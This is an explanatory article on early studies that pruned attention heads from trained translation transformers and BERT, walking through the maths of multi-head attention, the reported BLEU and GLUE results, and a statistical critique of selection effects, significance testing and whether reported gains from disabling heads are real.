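# Early findings that most attention heads in translation and BERT models can be pruned

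## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to remove one?

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for machine translation. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another, and a layer usually has eight to sixteen of them working in parallel. BERT, which Google researchers built in 2018 for language-understanding tasks, uses the same components.

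In 2019 and 2020 several groups tested how many of these heads a trained model needs by switching heads off and measuring the effect. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from translation and BERT models that were already trained. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained translation models further with a penalty that switched off most of their heads. Both groups reported that many heads could be removed with little loss of measured quality. How much we can conclude from this depends on what a head computes and how the researchers removed it.

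### Attention as a weighted average

For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors, one from each token the head can access. To get the weights, it takes the dot product of the current token's query vector with each accessible token's key vector. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then turns the dot products into positive weights that sum to 1. If the weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.7 times the first value vector plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.1 times the third.

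In symbols, with token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the vector $q$ of the token that supplies the query, head $h$ computes

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_q^h q)^\top (W_k^h x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x},q) = W_o^h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, W_v^h x_i .$$

The matrices $W_q^h$, $W_k^h$ and $W_v^h$ produce the queries, keys and values, and $W_o^h$ converts the average back to the full vector length. Dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the head's internal vectors, stops them from growing so large that training stalls. The four matrices stay fixed after training, but the weights $\alpha_i$ differ from sentence to sentence, so any description of what a head "does" refers to its average behaviour over some set of texts.

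### Many heads as a sum

A transformer layer runs $N_h$ heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. Michel and colleagues write the layer's attention output as a plain sum:

$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(\mathbf{x},q) = \sum_{h=1}^{N_h} \mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x},q).$$

The 2017 paper describes the same operation differently. There the layer concatenates the heads' averages into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix $W^O$. To see that the two descriptions agree, take eight heads whose averages $z_1,\dots,z_8$ have 64 numbers each. Stacked on top of one another they make a vector of 512 numbers, and $W^O$ is a 512-by-512 matrix. Now cut $W^O$ into eight vertical strips of 64 columns. In a matrix multiplication each column meets only one entry of the vector, so the first strip acts only on $z_1$, the second only on $z_2$, and so on:

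$$W^O \begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ \vdots \\ z_8 \end{pmatrix} = W_o^1 z_1 + \dots + W_o^8 z_8 .$$

Each strip is one head's $W_o^h$. The heads do not interact in this step, so it makes sense to remove one and leave the others unchanged.

To do so, Michel and colleagues put a mask variable $\xi_h$ in front of each head:

$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(\mathbf{x},q) = \sum_{h=1}^{N_h} \xi_h\, \mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x},q), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0,1\}.$$

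When every $\xi_h$ is 1, the model is unchanged. Setting one of them to 0 replaces that head's output with zeros, which is called zeroing the head. The other heads in the layer produce the same output as before and are not scaled up to compensate. Later layers receive different vectors, so they compute different attention weights. Zeroing a head differs from forcing it to weight all tokens equally, because a head with equal weights still passes on an average of the sentence.

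### What remains when a whole layer loses its heads

A layer with no heads still passes its input on, because the residual connection carries each vector around the attention step and adds it back afterwards. The output of the step is $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$, where $\mathrm{Sublayer}(x)$ is the attention output and LayerNorm rescales the resulting vector. If every head in the layer is set to zero, $x$ remains in the sum.

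The layer also keeps its feed-forward network, a two-step network that transforms each token's vector separately. So a layer without heads still processes each token, but it moves no information between tokens. Michel and colleagues roughly estimate that attention accounts for only about a third of the parameters in the translation and BERT models they tested, so a model stripped of all its heads would keep most of its weights.

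### The models and where their heads sit

A translation transformer has two halves. The encoder reads the source sentence, and the decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Between them they use attention in three places:

- **Encoder self-attention:** source tokens attend to source tokens, in both directions.
- **Decoder self-attention:** target tokens attend to themselves and to earlier target tokens. The model blocks access to later ones, which it has yet to produce.
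- **Cross-attention:** target tokens attend to source tokens. The queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder.

Of the three types of attention, only cross-attention carries information from the source sentence to the decoder, and Voita and colleagues point out that translation is impossible without it.

BERT has only an encoder, so it has only self-attention. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two sizes of the model in *BERT*, and the smaller, BERT-base, is the relevant one here.

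| Model | Layers | Heads per attention step | Vector length | Heads in total | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-base | 6 encoder, 6 decoder | 8 | 512 | 144 (48 of each type) | 65 million |
| Transformer-big | 6 encoder, 6 decoder | 16 | 1,024 | 288 (96 of each type) | 213 million |
| BERT-base | 12 | 12 | 768 | 144 | 110 million |

Voita and colleagues used the base translation model, mostly to translate from English to Russian. Michel and colleagues used the large translation model, to translate from English to French, and BERT-base. In all three models, each head works with internal vectors of 64 numbers.

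Percentages of heads removed are not directly comparable across studies because the denominator varies. Pruning 40 of the 48 encoder heads in Transformer-base removes 83% of the encoder heads, but only 28% of all heads in the model.

### How the studies measured quality

For translation the measure is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed as a cheap substitute for human evaluation. It compares a machine translation with a human reference and counts how many of its single words, word pairs, triples and quadruples also occur in the reference. A repeated word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. The score is the geometric mean of these four proportions $p_1,\dots,p_4$, times a brevity penalty BP that lowers the score of translations shorter than their references:

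$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \times \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right).$$

Papers usually multiply BLEU scores by 100. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) showed that scores from different papers are hard to compare, because the way a script splits text into tokens can shift them by more than the gain a new method reports. Differences within one study are more informative, though small ones still matter little to a reader of the translations. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared BLEU with human judgements on thousands of pairs of translation systems. When the gap was 0.27 BLEU, the judges preferred the higher-scoring system about half the time, no better than chance. Agreement reached 65% at a gap of 1.06 and 80% at 2.34.

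Those figures average over all kinds of pairs of systems. When one system was an improved version of the other, a gap of 2 BLEU matched human judgement about 90% of the time, compared with about 55% for unrelated systems. A pruned model and its original are closely related, so BLEU is probably more reliable in these studies. But a loss of one or two tenths of a point is still too small to expect a human judge to notice it reliably.

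For BERT, the usual measure is accuracy on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. In MNLI, the largest, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In RTE, it decides only whether the first implies the second. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. MRPC and QQP test for paraphrase, and in SST-2 the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. Guessing gives about one third on MNLI and about one half on a balanced two-way task, so a model that falls to those levels has stopped working. BERT-base scored 84.6% on MNLI and 66.4% on RTE in the original BERT paper.

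BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from unlabelled text, chiefly by predicting words hidden from it. In fine-tuning, researchers add a small output layer and continue training all the weights on labelled examples of a single task. This produces a separate copy of BERT for each task, so a head may be dispensable in the copy for MNLI but useful in the copy for RTE. MNLI has 393,000 training examples, while RTE has only 2,500. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the best run. A one-point change on RTE is therefore less reliable than the same change on MNLI.

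### Two ways to take heads out

The simplest procedure is to remove heads without retraining the model. The researcher takes a finished model, sets some of the $\xi_h$ to 0, leaves every other weight alone and runs the test again. This shows whether that particular network depends on those heads. If removing a head makes little difference, the head may contribute nothing, or another head may supply the same information. Two heads that duplicate each other will each look useless when removed one at a time, even if removing both would hurt performance. The effect of removing many heads therefore can't be found by adding up the effects of removing each one alone.

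A drop in the score is also ambiguous. The lost information may have been essential, or the later layers may have received vectors unlike any they received in training, a problem that a little more training might have fixed.

Pruning with further training lets the network adapt to the loss of heads. Voita and colleagues start from a finished model and multiply each head by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that takes the place of $\xi_h$ in the formula above. Training then continues, and the remaining weights adapt as gates close. This tests whether a network with fewer heads can do the task when it starts from a good solution. A high final score does not show that the removed heads did nothing in the original model, since the remaining heads may have taken over their function. When Voita and colleagues pruned only encoder heads, they partly guarded against this by freezing the decoder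 so that it could not compensate, although the rest of the encoder could still adjust.

The number of heads the same model needs can therefore depend on whether it is retrained after heads are removed. The number should usually be higher without retraining, because the network cannot adjust to the loss.

### What the 2017 results led researchers to expect

When these studies began, the evidence favoured having several heads. In "Attention Is All You Need", Vaswani and colleagues argued that a single head can form only one average per token, which blurs together information from different places. Several heads let a layer attend to several places at once. The paper also showed attention patterns in which heads seemed to perform different tasks, including two that appeared to link the word "its" to what it referred to.

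"Attention Is All You Need" tested the effect of the number of heads by training versions of its base model for English-to-German translation with different numbers of heads. The more heads a version had, the narrower each one was, so the amount of computation stayed the same.

| Heads per attention step | Vector length per head | BLEU (development set) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 25.5 |
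| 8 | 64 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 25.4 |

Eight heads beat one by 0.9 BLEU, the "almost 1 BLEU point" that Voita and colleagues cite in their introduction. Four heads gave most of that gain, and 32 did slightly worse than four. A reader of this table would still have expected pruning to hurt translation quality considerably. The single head in the 2017 model used all 512 dimensions, while a Transformer-base layer that loses seven of its eight heads keeps one 64-dimensional head and only an eighth of its attention parameters.

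But every model in the table was trained and tested with the same number of heads, so the table doesn't show whether a model trained with eight heads still uses all eight afterward. Michel (2020) writes in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, an article explaining the 2019 paper, that sixteen heads are better than one during training, but many of them are redundant at test time.

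## What happens when one head is removed, or a layer keeps only one?

Michel and colleagues reached that conclusion by switching off heads in trained models and testing the models again. In the first experiment, they zeroed one head, scored the model, and restored the head before moving on to the next. In the second, they zeroed all but one head in a single layer. They did not retrain the models, so the results describe two particular networks as they were after their original training.

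The first network was a pretrained Transformer-big for English-to-French translation. With all its heads, it scored 36.05 BLEU on newstest2013, a test set of news articles. The second was BERT-base, which Michel and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI and scored on the "matched" validation set, whose texts come from the same kinds of sources as the training texts.

A different sample of test sentences would give a slightly different score, so the researchers used significance tests to separate real changes from chance, with a threshold of p < 0.01. For translation, they used paired bootstrap resampling. This method creates 1,000 new test sets by drawing sentences at random from the original, allowing repeats, and scores both versions of the model on each one. The difference is significant if the ranking of the two versions almost never flips. For BERT, they used a t-test, which compares the difference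 between two averages with the variation expected from sampling.

### Removing one head at a time

The paper gives results for all 96 encoder self-attention heads in the translation model. Each number below is the change in BLEU after zeroing a single head.

| Head | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.31 | 0.06 |
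| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| 4 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| 6 | −0.53 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 8 | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
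| 11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 14 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Removing a single head changed the BLEU score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for half of those the score went up. For 73 of the 96, the score changed by 0.10 BLEU or less. Only four heads lowered the score by more than 0.27 BLEU when removed, the gap at which Kocmi and colleagues found that human judges did no better than chance. The largest drop, 0.53 BLEU, came from removing the sixth head in layer 1.

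Some of the eight effects may be due to chance. At a threshold of p < 0.01, a head with no real effect has a 1% chance of appearing significant, so 96 tests should produce about one false positive, or about two if the test was one-sided and the paper counted changes in either direction. Even with two expected, eight or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries if the tests were independent. So most of the eight effects are probably real, although we can't tell which ones from the test. Correcting for 96 tests would require a threshold of about 0.0001, and 1,000 resamples are too few to measure a probability that small.

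The table also shows that zeroing a head raised the score in 71 cases and lowered it in 22, an imbalance the paper doesn't discuss. The average change was a gain of about 0.03 BLEU. This is weak evidence that most heads do slight harm, because all 96 comparisons use the same intact model on the same sentences. If that model happened to score a little low on newstest2013, nearly every altered version would look slightly better next to it.

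For BERT, Michel and colleagues show a histogram of the scores instead of a table. Its scale runs from 82.4% to 83.8% accuracy, so removing a single head seems never to have lowered accuracy by much more than a percentage point. In a later article, they describe this BERT test as their first experiment and say they were surprised by how few heads had any effect.

The paper concludes from these results that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model", because each head was removed while all the others remained and could compensate for its loss. The second experiment limits this compensation by removing all but one head in a single layer.

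### Keeping one head in a layer

Michel and colleagues reduced each of the translation model's 18 attention layers to a single head, one layer at a time, while the other 17 layers kept all their heads. They tried each of the layer's 16 heads in turn and reported the best result for that layer. A layer with one head keeps one sixteenth of its attention parameters.

| Attention type | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
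|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | 0.12 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.36 |
| Cross-attention | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.24 |

*Change in BLEU on newstest2013 when the layer keeps only its best head.*

When a layer kept only one head, the translation model scored as well as before or slightly better for half of the 18 layers. The largest loss in any decoder self-attention layer was 0.04 BLEU. Losses exceeded 0.3 BLEU in four layers: the first and last encoder layers and the last two cross-attention layers.

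Reducing the last cross-attention layer to one head did far more damage than doing so in any other layer. Even with the best of its sixteen heads kept, the model fell from 36.05 to 22.49 BLEU, a loss of 13.56 points.

A plausible explanation is that this is the last layer where the decoder receives anything from the source sentence. A later cross-attention layer may supply source information that an earlier one misses, but after the last one, only a feed-forward network and the choice of the next word remain. The losses fit this explanation, since they are negligible in the first three cross-attention layers and then grow from 0.24 to 1.55 to 13.56. But because the model was not retrained, part of the damage may come from the final steps receiving unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

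The same layer shows that removing heads one at a time can understate how much they matter together. Michel and colleagues' histogram of the translation model's scores after single removals starts at 35.5 BLEU. If it covers every head, no single removal lowered the score by more than about 0.55 points. Fifteen losses of that size would total roughly 8 points, but removing fifteen heads from the last cross-attention layer lowered the score by at least 13.56. When only one head was removed, the others were evidently compensating for it.

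When one BERT layer at a time was reduced to a single head, accuracy fell by at most 0.96 percentage points, in the case of layer 9. The next largest loss was 0.72 points, for layer 8, and accuracy rose slightly for three layers. None of the 12 changes was statistically significant.

Michel and colleagues conclude that one head is enough at test time for most layers, provided that only one layer is reduced at a time and the rest of the model is intact. Neither model maintained its performance with only one head in every layer. The experiment also lacks a comparison with the same layer with no heads. Without that comparison, a good score with one head could mean that this head can replace all sixteen, or that the model barely needs attention in that layer. Another group later tested BERT with attention switched off or made uniform in whole layers, which bears on the second possibility.

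### Picking the winner on the test data

The one-head results look better than they are because Michel and colleagues used the same dataset to choose the best head in each layer and to report its score. The head with the highest score is usually good but also lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to new text. For example, if sixteen heads are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 BLEU, the highest score will be about 0.18 points too high on average.

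One of the paper's anonymous reviewers raised this point in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted it. The reviewer praised the experiments but was disappointed that the "soundbite" result, a layer reduced to a single head, depended on looking at the test set and on pruning one layer at a time. The researchers answered the first complaint with a new experiment, in which they kept the heads that performed best on newstest2013 and tested the model on newstest2014, a different set of news articles.

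| Attention type | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −1.96* | −0.57* | −0.45* | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.67* |
| Cross-attention | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.42* | −0.60* | −2.75* | −18.89* |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.31 | −0.66* | −0.03 |

*Change in BLEU on newstest2014 when the layer keeps the head that did best on newstest2013. An asterisk marks a significant change (p < 0.01).*

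The change was not significant in 9 of the 18 layers. Michel and colleagues say that similar findings hold, and the broad pattern does. Decoder self-attention still loses least, and the last cross-attention layer loses even more than before. But the median change across the 18 layers went from roughly zero to a loss of 0.37 BLEU, and only four layers now match or beat the intact model, down from nine. Some of this may be due to the new articles rather than to the loss of lucky selections, because both the text and the selection changed. Either way, if the criterion is no significant loss, the finding for translation holds for half the layers rather than most.

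For BERT, they chose the best head on 5,000 examples from the training set and scored it on the validation set as before.

| Layer | Head chosen on the validation set | Head chosen on training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| 5 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| 9 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
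| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 11 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 12 | −0.12 | −0.15 |

*Change in MNLI accuracy, in percentage points, when the layer keeps one head.*

In nine of the twelve layers the two columns are identical, presumably because the same head scored best both times. The largest difference is 0.12 points, so selection did little to inflate the BERT results. Again, none of the changes was significant. The reviewer called the additional results "very comforting" and adjusted the paper's score.

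### What "not significant" means here

"No significant change in 100% of BERT layers" does not rule out a real change, because a test can miss one when the dataset is too small. The probability that a test detects a real change of a given size is its statistical power.

For MNLI the arithmetic is short. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, list 9,796 examples in the matched test set, and the matched validation set is about the same size. Take 9,800 examples and an accuracy of 84%. If we treat the scores of the intact and the altered model as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

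$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.84 \times 0.16}{9800}} \approx 0.0052,$$

or about half a percentage point. For p < 0.01 a difference has to exceed 2.58 standard errors, which is about 1.35 points. No BERT layer lost that much. Layer 9, with its loss of 0.96 points, would get a p-value of about 0.07, and the 99% confidence interval would run from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.4. A test like this can't show that layer 9 is fine with one head. It would catch a true loss of 1.35 points only half the time, and to catch a loss four times out of five, the loss would have to be about 1.8 points.

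This calculation makes the test weaker than it needs to be, because the two samples aren't independent. Both versions of BERT answer the same questions, and they will mostly get the same ones right. A paired test takes advantage of this. Card and colleagues describe McNemar's test as the standard choice for comparing two classifiers on the same examples. It ignores every example that both models get right or both get wrong, and looks only at the rest. If $n_{10}$ is the number of examples that only the intact model gets right, and $n_{01}$ the number that only the altered model gets right, the test statistic is

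$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{n_{10}+n_{01}},$$

and a value above 6.63 is significant at p < 0.01. A loss of 0.96 points is a net loss of 94 examples. Suppose the two versions differ on 5% of the examples, with 292 that only the intact model gets right and 198 that only the altered one does. Then $\chi^2$ is $94^2/490$, or about 18, which is far beyond the threshold. For the loss to miss significance, the two versions would have to differ on more than 1,330 examples, nearly 14% of the total. That seems like a lot for two networks that share every weight and differ only in eleven missing heads.

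Michel and colleagues don't say whether their t-test was paired. It was probably unpaired, since it found no significant loss in layer 9, where a paired test probably would have. A paired test might also have found the 0.72-point loss in layer 8 significant, if the two versions of the model differed on fewer than about 750 examples.

The losses are still small, all under one point. With only one of the twelve heads in layer 9, BERT still answers about 83% of the questions correctly. The sizes of the losses are better evidence of redundancy in BERT than the absence of significant results. But small losses may matter more in combination. With the heads chosen on training examples, reducing a layer to one head lowered accuracy for 10 of the 12 layers, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when several layers are reduced at once.

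The translation tests raise the opposite concern, because changes as small as 0.15 BLEU were statistically significant. Card and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that a test set of 2,000 sentences gives only a 75% chance of detecting a difference of a full BLEU point. Their estimate comes from pairs of quite different English-to-German systems, for which swapping the two systems' translations of a sentence left the BLEU gap unchanged for only 9% to 19% of sentences. A translation model with one head removed probably produces many of the same translations as the intact model, so there is much less noise and small differences are easier to detect. Significance also depends on how consistent a change is from sentence to sentence, which is why one head in the single-removal table can have a significant gain of 0.15 BLEU while another head's equal gain is not significant.

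When a layer loses fifteen heads, the translations should change more, and the significance test should become less sensitive. On newstest2014, a loss of 0.42 BLEU was significant, but losses of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 were not. So the 50% of layers with "no significant change" include three that may well have lost around 0.3 BLEU and six that changed by 0.13 or less. A human reader would be unlikely to notice a change of either size.

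### Do the same heads matter on other texts?

Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head removals on texts from other domains, since a head that seems useless on news articles might still matter for other kinds of writing. For translation they used MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments with the slang and misspellings that news articles lack. For BERT they used the "mismatched" validation set of MNLI, whose sentences come from different kinds of sources than the training data.

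Michel and colleagues then compared the effect of removing each head across the two datasets. The correlation was 0.56 for translation and 0.68 for BERT. A correlation of 1 would mean that the effects on one dataset perfectly predict those on the other, and 0 would mean that they predict nothing. Squaring these values shows that the two sets of effects share 31% of their variation for translation and 46% for BERT.

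These figures are moderate, but they probably understate the agreement. Most heads have an effect close to zero, so much of the variation among them is measurement noise, and there is no reason to expect that noise to match between Reddit comments and news. The few heads with large effects matter more. Michel and colleagues report that heads with the highest effect in one domain tended to have the same effect in the other, and they call the most important heads "universally" important.

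That word is too strong. Each comparison used one trained network on two datasets for the same task, so it is weak evidence about other tasks or a second network trained in the same way. For BERT, there is direct evidence that the heads left after pruning can differ between training runs. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* describes a later study that removed the least important heads from BERT under several random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of a training run. A few heads survived under every seed and some never did, but about 70% survived under some seeds and not others. Agreement between seeds was only 0.1 to 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. According to the article, most BERT heads have equally low importance scores, so small chance differences in training decide which of them rank last.

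## Can BERT lose whole layers of attention, and does it sometimes improve?

Michel and colleagues could reduce a layer of BERT to a single head with little loss in performance, but they did not test a layer with no working heads. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) came closer in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They disabled heads in fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, first one at a time and then a whole layer at a time, and found that some scores rose. They presented this as a simple way to improve BERT. However, the largest gains amount to only a few test examples, and the heads they disabled still contributed to the model's output.

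### Uniform attention

Kovaleva and colleagues replaced a head's attention weights with $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens in the input, so that the head attended to every token equally. They did this instead of zeroing the head because they wanted to remove its learned attention pattern while still letting information flow through it.

For example, an input might have three tokens whose value vectors in one head are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 4). The learned weights for the current token are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

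| State of the head | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | (3.0, 0.8) |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (2.0, 2.0) |
| Zeroed | none | (0, 0) |

The uniform head outputs the same average of the three value vectors for every token, whereas the intact head's output would differ from token to token.

When all 12 heads in a layer have uniform attention, the layer's attention output simplifies. Leaving out constant terms, it is

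$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_o^h \,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} W_v^h x_i = \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_o^h W_v^h\Big)\,\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the token vectors. The query and key matrices no longer matter, and the 12 heads act as one fixed matrix that adds the same vector to every token. The layer can still mix information across the sentence, but it can't select any of it. So Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether BERT needs the learned attention patterns in a layer, which is a narrower question than whether it needs attention there at all.

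### Scores with heads and layers disabled

BERT-base was fine-tuned separately on seven GLUE tasks: MNLI, QNLI, QQP, RTE, MRPC, SST-2 and STS-B, in which the model rates how similar two sentences are. On every task, disabling some heads raised the score and disabling others lowered it. The best gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, even disabling a randomly chosen head raised the score on average.

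The largest gain, 3.2 points on RTE, came from disabling the whole first layer by giving all 12 of its heads uniform attention. On QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points, though it is unclear from the paper whether this figure covers only the first layer or every layer.

Two heads did seem to matter, since the RTE and STS-B models both relied on the first head in layer 4 and the twelfth head in layer 2. Kovaleva and colleagues examined these heads on random inputs and found high weights on words that appeared in both sentences. Comparing the two sentences word by word is a sensible strategy for either task. The agreement between the models is better evidence than one model's result would be, because they had different training and test examples.

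### Is the improvement real?

RTE and MRPC, the tasks with the largest gains, have very small validation sets. *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, Hugging Face's description page for a widely used copy of the data, lists 277 validation examples for RTE and 408 for MRPC. We can use these sizes to convert the changes into numbers of answers.

| Task | Validation examples | Intact accuracy | Reported change | Change in correct answers |
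|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 64.6% | +3.2 points (first layer disabled) | about +9 |
| MRPC | 408 | 82.3% | +1.2 points (best single head disabled) | about +5 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 84.4% | up to −0.2 points (layer disabled) | up to −11 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 78.6% | up to −0.2 points (layer disabled) | up to −20 |

The MRPC row is based on the assumption that the gain is in accuracy, but it could be in F1, a measure combining precision and recall that Kovaleva and colleagues also used for that task. The "significant boost" they describe on RTE is nine more correct answers, which is fewer than the model may have lost on either QNLI or MNLI.

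They report no significance test. Under the McNemar test described earlier, a net gain of nine is significant at the lenient level of p < 0.05 only if the intact and altered models differ in correctness on at most 21 of the 277 examples. That would be few for a model that gets a third of the answers wrong and has lost the attention patterns of an entire layer.

Even if the 3.2-point gain were statistically significant, it would need a correction for selection, because it is the most striking of 84 layer results (12 layers on seven tasks). Suppose that disabling a layer changes 30 of the 277 RTE answers from right to wrong or the reverse, with either direction equally likely. The net effect of one layer has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5 answers. The best of 12 independent layers would gain about 1.63 standard deviations on average, which is about nine answers, or 3.2 points.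 Chance alone could therefore produce a gain this large.

Disabling heads one at a time gives 144 chances per task for a score to rise by luck. If disabling each head changed only five MRPC answers, and each change was again equally likely to help or hurt, we would expect about one head in 32, or four or five of the 144, to turn all five answers from wrong to right.

Disabling a random head helped on average on MRPC and RTE, which selection does not explain. But if the one intact model scored low by chance, most altered versions would look better. The same caveat applies to Michel and colleagues' translation results.

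The intact model could quite possibly have scored low by chance on these tasks. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) notes that earlier researchers had found fine-tuning on RTE "particularly unstable". *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) reports that GLUE validation accuracy depended on the random seed, so the researchers fine-tuned six times per task and calculated confidence intervals. Kovaleva and colleagues report no repeated runs.

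Their MNLI model was also weak, scoring 78.6%. The BERT-base model that Michel and colleagues fine-tuned stayed above 82% on the same validation set with any single head removed. A poorly fine-tuned model has more room to improve, so its gain from disabling heads might not carry over to a better model.

A fairer test would choose the layer on one set of examples and measure the gain on another, over many training runs. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) used a similar design for a different purpose. It split the validation data in half, chose the best saved version of each model on one half and scored it on the other, with 20 random seeds. Without such a test, there is little reason to believe disabling the first layer improves BERT.

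The small losses on QNLI and MNLI are more informative. The measured loss on MNLI was 0.2 points, and its 99% confidence interval rules out a true loss of more than about 1.7 points, even if we treat the two scores as independent samples, which exaggerates the uncertainty. At least one layer of BERT-base can therefore do without its learned attention patterns on MNLI, as long as the other 11 keep theirs. This fits Michel and colleagues' finding that reducing the first layer to one head lowered the score on the same task by just 0.01 points.

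### Five attention patterns

Kovaleva and colleagues had a second argument for redundancy, which was that many heads have similar attention maps. An attention map is a square table of a head's weights on one input, with a row for each current token and a column for each token it attends to. They sorted the maps into five types:

- **Vertical:** every token attends mainly to the same one or two tokens, which form vertical stripes. These are usually the markers that BERT adds to its input, one at the start and one at the end of each sentence.
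- **Diagonal:** each token attends to the one before or after it.
- **Vertical and diagonal:** a mixture of the two.
- **Block:** in tasks with two sentences, tokens attend to others in their own sentence.
- **Heterogeneous:** the pattern varies with the input and has no fixed shape.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained an image classifier to label the rest. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps, so the percentages are approximate. The share of maps classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP. They treat this as an upper limit on the share of heads that might track linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and markers.

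However, similar attention maps are weak evidence that heads are redundant, because a map gives only the weights $\alpha_i$. Two heads that both attend to the previous word can have different value and output matrices, and so pass on different information about that word.

A head can show a clear linguistic pattern without being important. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that linked words in the same semantic frame, a type of situation with set roles, such as a sale with a buyer, a seller and goods. They took 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database in which linguists have marked these roles, and kept only linked words at least two tokens apart to rule out heads that attend to neighbouring words. Then they measured how much weight each of the 144 heads in pre-trained BERT gave to the marked links.

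Two heads stood out, with average weights of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave a high weight to "he" when processing "agitated". Both heads exceeded the 99th percentile, but one or two of any 144 heads will, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

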